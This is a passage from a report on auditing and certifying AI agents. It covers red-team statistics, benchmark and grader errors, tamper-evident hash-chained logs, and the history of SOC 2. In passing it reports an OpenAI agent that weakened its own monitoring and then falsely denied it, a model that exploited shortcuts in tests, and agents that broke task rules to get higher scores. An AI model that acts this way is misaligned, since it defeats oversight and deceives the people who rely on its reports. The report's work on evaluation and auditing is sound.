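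Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result on 520 test prompts should change a buyer's mind about an agent. If the buyer starts out thinking that failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 are equally likely, the clean result should lower the estimated chance of the worse rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result should lower it only to 44%. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, checked eight existing test suites in this way and found them large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

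### Why hostile cases don't give a failure rate

The 3/n rule works only if the tests are like a random sample of what the agent will encounter in use. The shop could get close to this by drawing 1,000 past customer conversations at random and replaying them. Red-teamers instead look for the conversations most likely to cause trouble.

Fifty hostile test runs without a failure therefore don't show that the agent fails in less than 6% of real conversations, or even of real attacks. The failure rate over all conversations may be much lower, since few customers try to steal, but the rate against a determined thief may be much higher, because someone who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others.

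Red-team results are also hard to compare between firms. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, a tester who tries it once per case will report a success rate of about 5%, while one who tries it ten times per case and counts any success will report about 40% for the same agent.

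A well-chosen attack can still give a buyer strong evidence. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against an agent that a buyer thought equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the chance that the agent is unsafe drops to 10%. The buyer would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause harm once in 1,000 tries to get as much evidence. But an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence of whether an agent is safe. A certifier would need to test its attacks on agents it already knew to be safe or unsafe, and publish the success rates for both groups.

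### Errors in the benchmarks

The calculations so far hold only if the tests are correct, and many are not. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had faults in their scoring and seven had faults in their tasks. An agent could score 100% on one, SWE-Lancer, without completing any task. Another overstated agents' ability to write correct code for graphics chips by 31 percentage points.

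They also found a problem in τ-bench, the benchmark that the refund shop's tests follow. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers in the benchmark ask for things the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is that nothing changes. All ten of the shop's hostile cases have the same weakness. An agent that crashed whenever a customer demanded $400 would leave the database unchanged and pass all fifty runs. The shop can fix this by adding a legitimate request to each hostile case, so the agent must refuse the $400 and still refund the cracked bottle.

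Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found other errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answers in the key. Agents scored significantly higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest check so far for faults in AI benchmarks. An AI agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use, and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest of the nine fields. About half of the faults in the safety and alignment benchmarks were in the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work.

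The AI auditor also made mistakes. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major faults it reported, or 91% if partial agreement counts. The auditor also found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had set out to fix. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but even half the reported fault rate would be a problem for a certificate with a 95% pass mark.

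Grading faults can make good agents look worse than they are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In most of these cases the agent had succeeded in a way the grader didn't recognise, and in the rest the task was impossible. The study didn't cover recorded successes, so it doesn't measure how often an agent passes when it should fail, which is the more dangerous error for a safety standard. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs on WorkArena, which is encouraging for the refund shop because WorkArena's graders check records in business software, much as the shop's code grader checks its database.

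Careful checking improves a benchmark but doesn't guarantee that it stays reliable. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 coding problems and kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that faults remained, and the company eventually stopped using the benchmark. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites this as evidence that a single human review is not enough for a benchmark's lifetime.

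### When the grading software goes wrong

A correct task can still produce a wrong score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found an example in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a respected public ranking. Its operators had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two set-ups, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On tasks that involved the database, the general set-up scored 13 points lower, which suggested that general-purpose agents are much less accurate than those built for a specific task.

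In fact, the grader ran only if a conversation ended in a certain way. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped, so the software graded only 51% of its runs and recorded the others as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs under the same rule, the agent's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. But most of the gain came from tasks on which an unchanged database counts as a pass, the weakness Zhu and colleagues had criticised. On tasks that required changing the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%.

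Liu also tested how grader updates affect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. One announced correction moved a Gemini model from ninth place to a tie for fifth without anyone rerunning the model. In another case, the new software misread four old files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. A certifier that regrades old results after changing its grader, as customers leaving Evals had to, must therefore check the regrading too.

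The leaderboard's operators confirmed Liu's findings about their ranking within five weeks and added warnings, but by early November they had not changed the numbers. Few commercial vendors publish enough for an outsider to find such errors.

### Would another tester get the same score?

Public results give little reason to expect that agent tests can measure safety well enough to serve as a standard. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 results on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences arose because the organisations used different settings, which a standard could prescribe.

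A standard can't remove the variation between repeated runs of the same test. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times on 32 test points. The overall score barely changed, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9, but 16 of the 32 points passed on some runs and failed on others. A certificate based on the average score would have been stable, but the result of one that required the agent to pass particular points could have changed from run to run.

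Comparing two agents takes even more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had six pairings of a coding agent and a model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results from identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the six averages differed from one another. A comparison based on three runs of each favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Fewer repeats are enough when a test has many tasks. The paper cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point improvement on a set of 500 coding tasks takes about nine runs of the whole set, and a one-point improvement about 36.

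The flight-delay experiment also shows why a standard should report rule-breaking separately from performance. The agent broke the task's rules about data in ten of the 312 runs, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. A buyer who looked only at scores would have chosen a result obtained by breaking the rules.

### How many failures do graders miss?

Model graders can agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *ClawTrack* (2026), a Claude grader reached 0.851 against human experts on 50 sampled steps, while the three experts reached 0.874 among themselves. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports 0.84 to 0.92 for graders that had notes on what the agent should achieve along the way.

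Results are worse on some other tasks. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared model graders with human graders on 128 runs of a phone agent. The better model grader was too lenient on 79 criteria and too strict on 69. These errors nearly cancel out in an average score, but judging one agent too strictly doesn't undo the harm of judging another too leniently. A second model grader was too lenient on 188 criteria.

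For safety, the share of real failures a grader catches matters more than its overall agreement with experts. If 2% of conversations contain a wrong refund, a grader that passes everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but a sample of 50 steps may contain too few serious failures to show how well the grader catches them.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured how many failures an automatic check caught in a real product, their start-up's agent for ordering food and drink. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects and the check flagged none.

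The model grader had flagged many of the problems, with notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only brand voice, personalization and understanding of the customer's intent, so it filed nearly all its notes about faulty order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation had failed didn't use those scores anyway, and checked only for crashes and a few fixed conditions. These figures come from one company and shouldn't be taken as typical of model graders, but an auditor who only confirmed that the company used a model grader would have missed this mistake.

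Missed failures also weaken the 3/n rule. If a grader catches a share s of failures, a clean result rules out only failure rates above 3/(s × n). If the grader catches one failure in four, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 1,000 clean tests, four times the limit for a grader that catches every failure. A standard could require testers to plant known failures among the test conversations and report how many the grader finds. This would take little effort, and it would also show some of the effect of a grader's favouritism toward its own model family.

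### How quickly results go out of date

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% in November 2026. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

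These gains in ability don't necessarily make an agent more dangerous. But companies will want to switch to the better model, and an annual certificate may then describe an agent that no longer exists. If the refund shop had certified an agent built on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in January 2026, the certificate would have outlasted the model, which OpenAI planned to remove in December 2026. The new model might follow the refund policy more closely but be vulnerable to a trick that the old one resisted.

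An agent can also change without the company's knowledge. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed every agent's version and every model's name in their experiment, but they could not control or record which build of a model the hosting service ran. AIUC's standard requires quarterly retests, which shorten the time such a change can go unnoticed. A retest after every change of model, instructions or tools would be better and would cost the shop only $20 in tokens.

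The world around the agent also changes. The programs in the flight-delay experiment kept only a third of their improvement when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tried them on flights from a later year. Thieves will invent new tricks. If a certifier publishes its attacks, a developer can teach an agent to refuse those exact requests without making it any better at recognising new ones. The certifier therefore has to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, which makes results from different years harder to compare. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

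### What agent tests can support now

Many useful safety tests are incomplete. A crash test covers only a few kinds of collision, and a penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break into a company's systems, can't prove there is no other way in. Kaur makes the same point about medicine. After harmful drugs such as thalidomide passed small trials, regulators kept using trials but demanded larger ones and limited each claim to what its trial could support.

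Agent tests have some value, but a certificate based on them may not work as well as a car's crash rating. Customers buy a car of the same design as the one tested, whereas an agent may have a new model by the time a business installs it. Researchers can also compare crash ratings with injuries on real roads. An agent standard needs a similar comparison between certified and uncertified agents, and insurers are best placed to make it because they will see the claims.

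Until then, a certifier can defend some narrow claims. It can state that a named version of an agent withstood a list of known attacks on a given date, and report how many times it ran each attack. Zhang and colleagues call automated grading a "regression floor", meaning that it can catch the return of old problems but can't replace human review. If the certifier samples ordinary conversations at random and uses a grader of known accuracy, it can also put an upper limit on how often common failures occur. For example, it could certify that an agent gives the wrong refund in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations after about 300 tests with no detected failures, if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the certifier would need about 600 such tests.

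A failed test supports a stronger claim than a passed one. If a tester can repeatedly get the agent to pay out four refunds of $100, the agent has a fault, whatever its average score. Testing is therefore useful to a buyer even when it can't show that the agent is safe.

No affordable number of tests will show that an agent loses a large sum less than once in a million conversations. For failures like that, a standard would do better to require a safeguard outside the agent. The shop's payment system could refuse any refund that takes a customer's total above $100 unless an employee approves it. An auditor can check that rule by reading a few lines of ordinary code and running a handful of tests, because the code gives the same result every time for the same input.

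## What makes an evaluation record auditable?

Suppose a certifier states that version 3.2 of a shop's refund agent withstood ten known attacks in September. An insurer who didn't see the tests has only the evaluation record to rely on. The record therefore has to contain enough detail to check the statement, and the shop must not be able to change the record unnoticed.

An auditor also needs a precise claim to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when its author has fixed four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The records may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. If the shop loses its log for one afternoon, the auditor should call the claim undecidable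 and name the missing record, rather than assume that the agent behaved or misbehaved that afternoon.

### A record for the refund agent

An outsider would need at least the following. The entries are invented.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | No payment outside the policy in ten hostile cases, run five times each; no ordinary case worse than in the pilot |
| Agent and model | Refund agent 3.2 on GPT-5.6 Sol; exact build on OpenAI's servers unknown |
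| Instructions | Prompt version 14, refund policy version 7 |
| Tool permissions | Check identity, look up orders, read policy, refund up to $100, send confirmation |
| Test set | Version 5, with 30 ordinary and 10 hostile cases; GPT-5.6 Sol plays the customer |
| Limits | Ten turns per conversation |
| Graders | Code grader 2.1; Claude Opus 4.5 with question list 4, which caught 19 of 20 planted failures |
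| Runs | 203 started, 3 stopped when the test database failed to reset, 200 graded |
| Results | Hostile: 50 of 50 passed. Ordinary: 147 of 150 passed, or 148 after one override |
| Human override | Case 17, run 4: model grader failed the agent for a cold tone; reviewer changed this to a pass and gave reasons |
| Dates | Plan registered 7 September 2026, runs on 10 September, report on 14 September |
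| People | Names of those who wrote the cases, ran them, changed the grade and approved the release |

The three stopped runs are probably harmless, but the auditor should be able to read their logs to check whether the shop stopped them because they were going badly.

Overrides can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A reader who sees only one figure can't tell how much the result depended on the reviewers' judgement.

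An auditable record also states the test's limits, such as the number of tokens or turns allowed, because they can change the result. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI. A refund agent that refuses a fraudulent request for ten turns might likewise approve it on the thirtieth.

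The record should also show how the test developed. If the shop rewrote a hostile case three times until the agent passed, an insurer would want to know. NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, advises outside evaluators to document each change they make while refining a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

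*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that one missing detail can make a rule that a computer can test impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If the shop's log shows that the agent issued a refund but not the amount, nobody can tell whether it kept to the $100 limit. The log should also include failed attempts. If an agent tries to pay $400, the payment system refuses, and the agent then sends $100, a log of completed payments won't show that it tried to exceed the limit.

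### How to make later changes visible

After an expensive mistake, the shop might be tempted to edit its record. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any data into a short string of characters called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one.

Each entry in the chain gets a hash computed from the entry itself and the hash before it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and logging agents' actions, uses a formula of this form:

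h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. With invented hashes shortened to four characters, part of the shop's log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hostile case 4, run 1: passed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Hostile case 4, run 2: failed, paid four refunds of $100 | 7c1e | b93a |
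| 3 | Hostile case 4, run 3: passed | b93a | 20f5 |

Suppose a manager changes entry 2 to "passed". Its hash becomes, say, e48d, but entry 3 still contains b93a, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The auditor would also detect a deletion of entry 2, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e, not b93a. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, also numbers its entries, so its check shows whether an entry was deleted or edited.

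However, the manager could change entry 2 and then recompute every later hash, leaving no mismatch in the chain. To prevent this, the shop has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control while testing is still going on. That hash depends on every earlier entry, so this one short string is enough to reveal later changes to any of them. A timestamping service that follows the internet standard RFC 3161 can sign the hash together with the time, without needing to see the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that places such hashes on a blockchain instead. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without an outside copy, outsiders still have to trust whoever operates the log.

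Digital signatures add evidence of who vouched for the log. The tester signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But signed entries can still be false, and a timestamp proves only that the log existed by a certain time. If the tester edits the log Monday afternoon, it can get a genuine timestamp for the edited version that evening.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they are protected, from unprotected to append-only, hash-chained and finally signed. The added delay is not a good reason to leave logs unprotected. In their tests, checking an agent's actions before they happened and recording them in a tamper-evident log added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. If each of the 1,400 steps in a full round of the shop's tests took that much longer, the round would take about 12 more seconds.

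### Runs that nobody logged

A hash chain can't reveal a run that was never added to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as an explicit non-goal for this reason. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for actions that passed through its own checkpoint.

Zhao proves the point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the shop ran its hostile cases fifty times and the agent passed every time. In the other, the shop also did a fifty-first run, in which the agent paid out $400, but never logged that run. The logs, hashes and signatures are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both, and the only safe verdict is "undecidable". One genuine record of a forbidden payment can contradict the shop's claim, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no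 such record is missing.

Discarding runs can make a weak agent look good. An agent that fails 2% of hostile runs has a 36% chance of getting through fifty without a failure. If the tester can try three rounds of fifty and log only the best, the chance of a clean record rises to 74%.

Registering the plan in advance narrows this gap. Before testing, the shop would send the certifier the agent's version, the graders and a list of 200 numbered runs. It would have to account for every run, including any that crashed. The shop could still rehearse in private and register only when it expected to pass, so the certifier should hold back some cases until registration. Even then, the shop could run those cases on a second copy of the agent and submit the better results. Public records show almost no sign of registration so far. Reuel and colleagues' survey of 635 benchmarks had a field for a link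 to an advance plan, and it was empty for all of them.

It's safer for the certifier to run the tests and keep the log itself, because the shop then can't discard a failure. But the insurer has to trust the certifier, and the certifier has to confirm that it received the agent customers will use. Hashes help with this confirmation, because if the shop's code and instructions have the same hash in the test and in daily use, they are the same files.

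### Who should write the log?

The harness, the software that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls, usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 harnesses and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness itself. Three had only an append-only log that they wrote themselves, and the other thirteen had no such protection. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

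Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added an invented sentence. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the false entries after the harness wrote them.

Logs can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such faults left gaps in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with one company's model.

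Careful reading won't reliably catch such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, an AI reader built on Claude flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. An automatic check that compared the harness's log with a second log kept outside it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

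The agent itself is an even worse record-keeper. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. An auditor can detect the false denial without knowing why the agent behaved that way, as long as a separate system recorded what happened and the agent had no permission to change that system.

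The refund shop's payment system could supply a second log, since every refund passes through it. During tests, a copy of that system can do the same. The model provider's records can serve as another check. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every model call matched their outside log exactly. If the shop reports 200 runs but the provider stored calls from 300, the auditor should ask about the other 100.

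Approvals need a second log most of all. One of the hostile customers claims that a supervisor has approved a $400 refund. If the agent believes this and writes "approved by supervisor", its log will record an approval that never happened. Zhao describes a similar case in which an agent's log shows that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The approval should come from a system the agent doesn't control and should specify the exact recipient and content. For the shop, a signed-in employee would approve a specific sum for a specific customer in the payment system.

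### Shared formats for reports and logs

If every testing vendor designs its own record format, an insurer will have trouble comparing the records. Researchers have proposed several common formats, which cover different parts of the problem.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for the circumstances of an audit: who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They checked 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025 and found that most described the test but not the conditions behind it. Only seven stated the auditors' access or resources, and only three gave details of how the auditors were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts. None said what would make its results obsolete, such as a change of model. These counts don't measure how good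 the tests were.

Evaluation Cards automatically combine information about models, benchmarks and results, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. Reuel and colleagues applied them to 5,816 models and 101,843 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure. No result on an agent benchmark included the limits on the run. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. Some evaluators may have kept these details without publishing them where the software could read them, but an insurer that relied on the public record wouldn't have them either.

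In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) present a file format of the same name for evaluation results. They found 31 different formats in use and built software that converts three common ones. An optional second file can hold an agent's full trace, including its tool calls. The format also records who ran the test and with what software, which can explain conflicting scores. One Llama model scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test with one testing program and 48.8 with another. Every Eval Ever keeps both results, and contributors correct errors by adding a notice instead of editing the old record.

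Some formats are narrower, such as STREAM, which covers tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few.

There is little evidence that people outside these projects have adopted the formats. Brundage and colleagues' proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), cites both Audit Cards and STREAM, but a citation doesn't show that an auditor has filled one in. Every Eval Ever has wider participation, with more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions by May 2026. But it rewards major contributors with co-authorship, so its users and authors overlap. Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever, and the two projects share several authors. Its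 developers are also connecting it to Hugging Face, where some of them work.

Official standards may replace these formats. An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by August 2026, according to Zhao. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published draft templates in July, but these cover only datasets and models, and NIST has left whole systems for later. The templates so far have no set place for the refund agent's payment limit or staff-approval rule.

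### Keeping the record for years

An insurance dispute may begin long after the test. By then the provider may have retired the model, making it impossible to run the agent again. The saved traces would be the only evidence of how the agent behaved, so the shop can't rely on a testing plan that deletes them after two weeks. The shop has reason to keep them for at least as long as someone could bring a claim, even if the law requires less.

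Keeping a full record creates a privacy problem, especially when it includes real customer conversations. In release tests, the shop can avoid most of this problem by using invented customers. For live conversations, *Mandato* stores a hash in place of each sensitive value. The shop can later show the original value to an auditor, who checks it against the hash. A short value such as a card number needs secret random characters added before hashing, or an outsider could discover it by trying every possible number.

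*aiAuthZ* similarly erases the encrypted contents of old entries permanently but keeps their hashes and decisions, so the chain still passes its check. It also logs the deletion. After a deletion, the auditor can still confirm that the agent issued a refund on a certain day but can no longer read the conversation to judge whether it should have. The shop may need to keep disputed conversations longer than ordinary ones.

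Hidden test cases need protection too. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive data and details of attacks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A certifier could publish a hash of its hidden cases before testing, let an auditor inspect the cases in private, and release them once it has replaced them. Anyone could then use the hash to check that the released cases were the ones it had used.

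A hosted tool can close while its customers still need their records, as OpenAI's Evals shows. A shop that relies on one should save the cases, graders, traces and results, not just the final scores. It should also have an outside service timestamp the files before the tool closes, because an insurer who doubts an exported file years later will have no original to compare it with. The certifier should keep its own copy, since a small shop may go out of business before a dispute ends.

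### Do open formats help standalone vendors?

An open format makes it cheaper to move records between tools, which helps a vendor win customers but also makes it easier for them to leave. Suppose a bank uses a model provider's free tool, and a vendor's standalone tool would be worth $20,000 a year more to it after paying the vendor's price. If moving the old tests and results costs $40,000, the bank loses $20,000 in the first year by switching. If an open format cuts that cost to $5,000, the bank gains $15,000. But the vendor's existing customers can also leave for $5,000, so it can't charge much more than an equally good rival.

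Vendors with few customers have more to gain from this than to lose. So do vendors that sell expert-written tests or trusted graders, because a rival that can read their old results still can't produce new ones of the same quality. Vendors that mainly store traces and draw charts are easier to replace.

A vendor may hesitate to pay for a format that will also help its competitors. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that no organisation has enough reason to build alone. They built converters for three testing programs, all of which are open-source research tools rather than commercial products.

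A common format also doesn't make scores from different tools comparable, as the two Llama results show, so customers still have a reason to stay with their current vendor.

Certifiers would benefit most clearly, since they could read traces from any tool that used the format.

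## How did security audits become a condition of doing business?

SOC 2 grew out of a problem in financial auditing. When a company hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the company's auditor has to know that the payroll figures are right. A payroll firm with 500 clients might have to open its records to 500 auditors. In 1992, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, issued SAS 70, a standard that let one auditor examine the payroll firm and write a report that all the clients' auditors could use.

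The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made SAS 70 reports much more common. It required managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, including controls at the outside firms they used. SAS 70 was about financial reporting, and each company chose what its auditor would check, so a hosting company could get a good report by leaving out its weakest defences. Hosting and software companies nevertheless began to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified", as if the report proved that they kept data safe.

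The AICPA introduced SOC reports in 2011, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. SOC 1 replaced SAS 70 for its original purpose, and SOC 2 gave buyers a report that was actually about security.

### What the auditor examines

For a SOC 2 report, the auditor compares a company's controls with the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. The current version dates from 2017 and began as a draft in September 2016, according to IAS Plus's *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria*. The criteria cover security, availability (whether the service is running when customers need it), processing integrity (whether it does its work completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add any of the other four.

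The criteria describe what a company should achieve, and the company chooses how. For example, a start-up that sells refund agents has to control changes to its software, and it might do so by requiring a second programmer to approve every change before release.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. The auditor might read the start-up's rule and confirm that its software blocks unapproved changes on 1 August. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If the start-up made 600 changes in that time, the auditor might pick 25 at random and check whether each was approved. If 10% of all changes were unapproved, the sample would have about a 93% chance of including at least one of them. If only 2% were unapproved, the chance would fall to about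 40%.

The auditor describes any exceptions and gives an overall opinion. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* points out, though companies like to call themselves "SOC 2 certified". Two companies with clean reports may have very different controls, so a careful buyer has to read the reports.

### How buyers made it compulsory

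Around 2010, companies were moving their payroll systems and customer databases to cloud vendors faster than anyone could check those vendors. Rieben (2026), in *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026*, recalls that buyers relied on vendors' own answers to spreadsheet questionnaires. Then some large buyers demanded an independent SOC 2 report. Within a few years, by his account, nobody could close a large corporate deal without one, although no law required it. Rieben is a partner in an audit firm that sells these reports, and "nobody" is probably an exaggeration, but his explanation fits the incentives.

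Suppose a seller spends 12 hours a year on each customer's security questionnaire, at $75 an hour. With 100 customers, that costs $90,000 a year. A SOC 2 report might cost $50,000 a year in fees and staff time, plus two hours per customer to answer follow-up questions, for a total of $65,000. With 20 customers, the questionnaires would cost $18,000 and the report $53,000. The report wouldn't save the smaller seller money, but the seller would buy one if a bank refused to sign a $200,000 contract without it.

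Once enough sellers have reports, a buyer can easily ask for one, and a seller without one looks suspicious. Compliance companies now use sellers' fear of being without one in their advertising. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, which sells compliance software, used billboards and an LED truck around New York's Tech Week in June to warn start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have. An advertisement is weak evidence of how many deals AI start-ups lose for lack of a report, but Scytale evidently expected its audience to recognise the problem.

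A standard needs more than a respected author to spread. In 1997 the AICPA helped launch WebTrust, a seal with which accountants vouched for online shops, but few shops bought it. A version for the companies that issue websites' security certificates did much better, because browser makers require those companies to have an outside audit.

### Who earns money from SOC 2

The AICPA writes the criteria for SOC 2 audits, and only licensed accounting firms can sign the reports. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) searched 24,041 of the AICPA's records on the quality of accounting firms and identified 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits.

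A third group sells software that prepares companies for the audit. Two of the best known are Vanta, founded in 2018, and Drata, founded in 2020. Their software connects to a customer's systems and collects evidence automatically, so staff don't have to send the auditor dozens of screenshots. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates Vanta's revenue at about $300 million a year and Drata's annual recurring revenue at $98 million in January 2025.

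Both companies grew large without writing the standard or signing the reports, which suggests that Braintrust and other sellers of agent tests could also prosper under someone else's standard. But Vanta entered a market where buyers already demanded a particular report. Sellers of agent tests have tools but no such demand yet, and a free tool from a model provider may take their customers before it develops.

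The software sellers have also gained some power over auditors. Journal of Accountancy reports that dozens of these sellers now compete, that they dominate online searches for SOC 2 services, and that some refer customers to accounting firms. An accounting firm that gets most of its work from one seller has a reason to please it, for example by finishing audits as quickly as the seller's advertisements promise.

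The AICPA treats this as a threat to auditors' independence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, an ethics guide from April 2026, warns against packages in which the software company sets the audit fee, and against deadlines that leave the auditor no say over how much evidence to gather. It also questions contracts that make the auditor pay the software company for access to the evidence. If a seller of agent tests referred its customers to certifiers, the certifiers would face the same pressures.

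### Payment cards and electrical fires

Card companies made a security standard compulsory more directly. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies published the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004, and two years later they founded a council to maintain it. A merchant needs a contract with a bank to accept cards, and the card companies require the bank to make the merchant comply. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while small ones can usually fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. A merchant that refuses to comply may be fined and may lose the ability to take cards.

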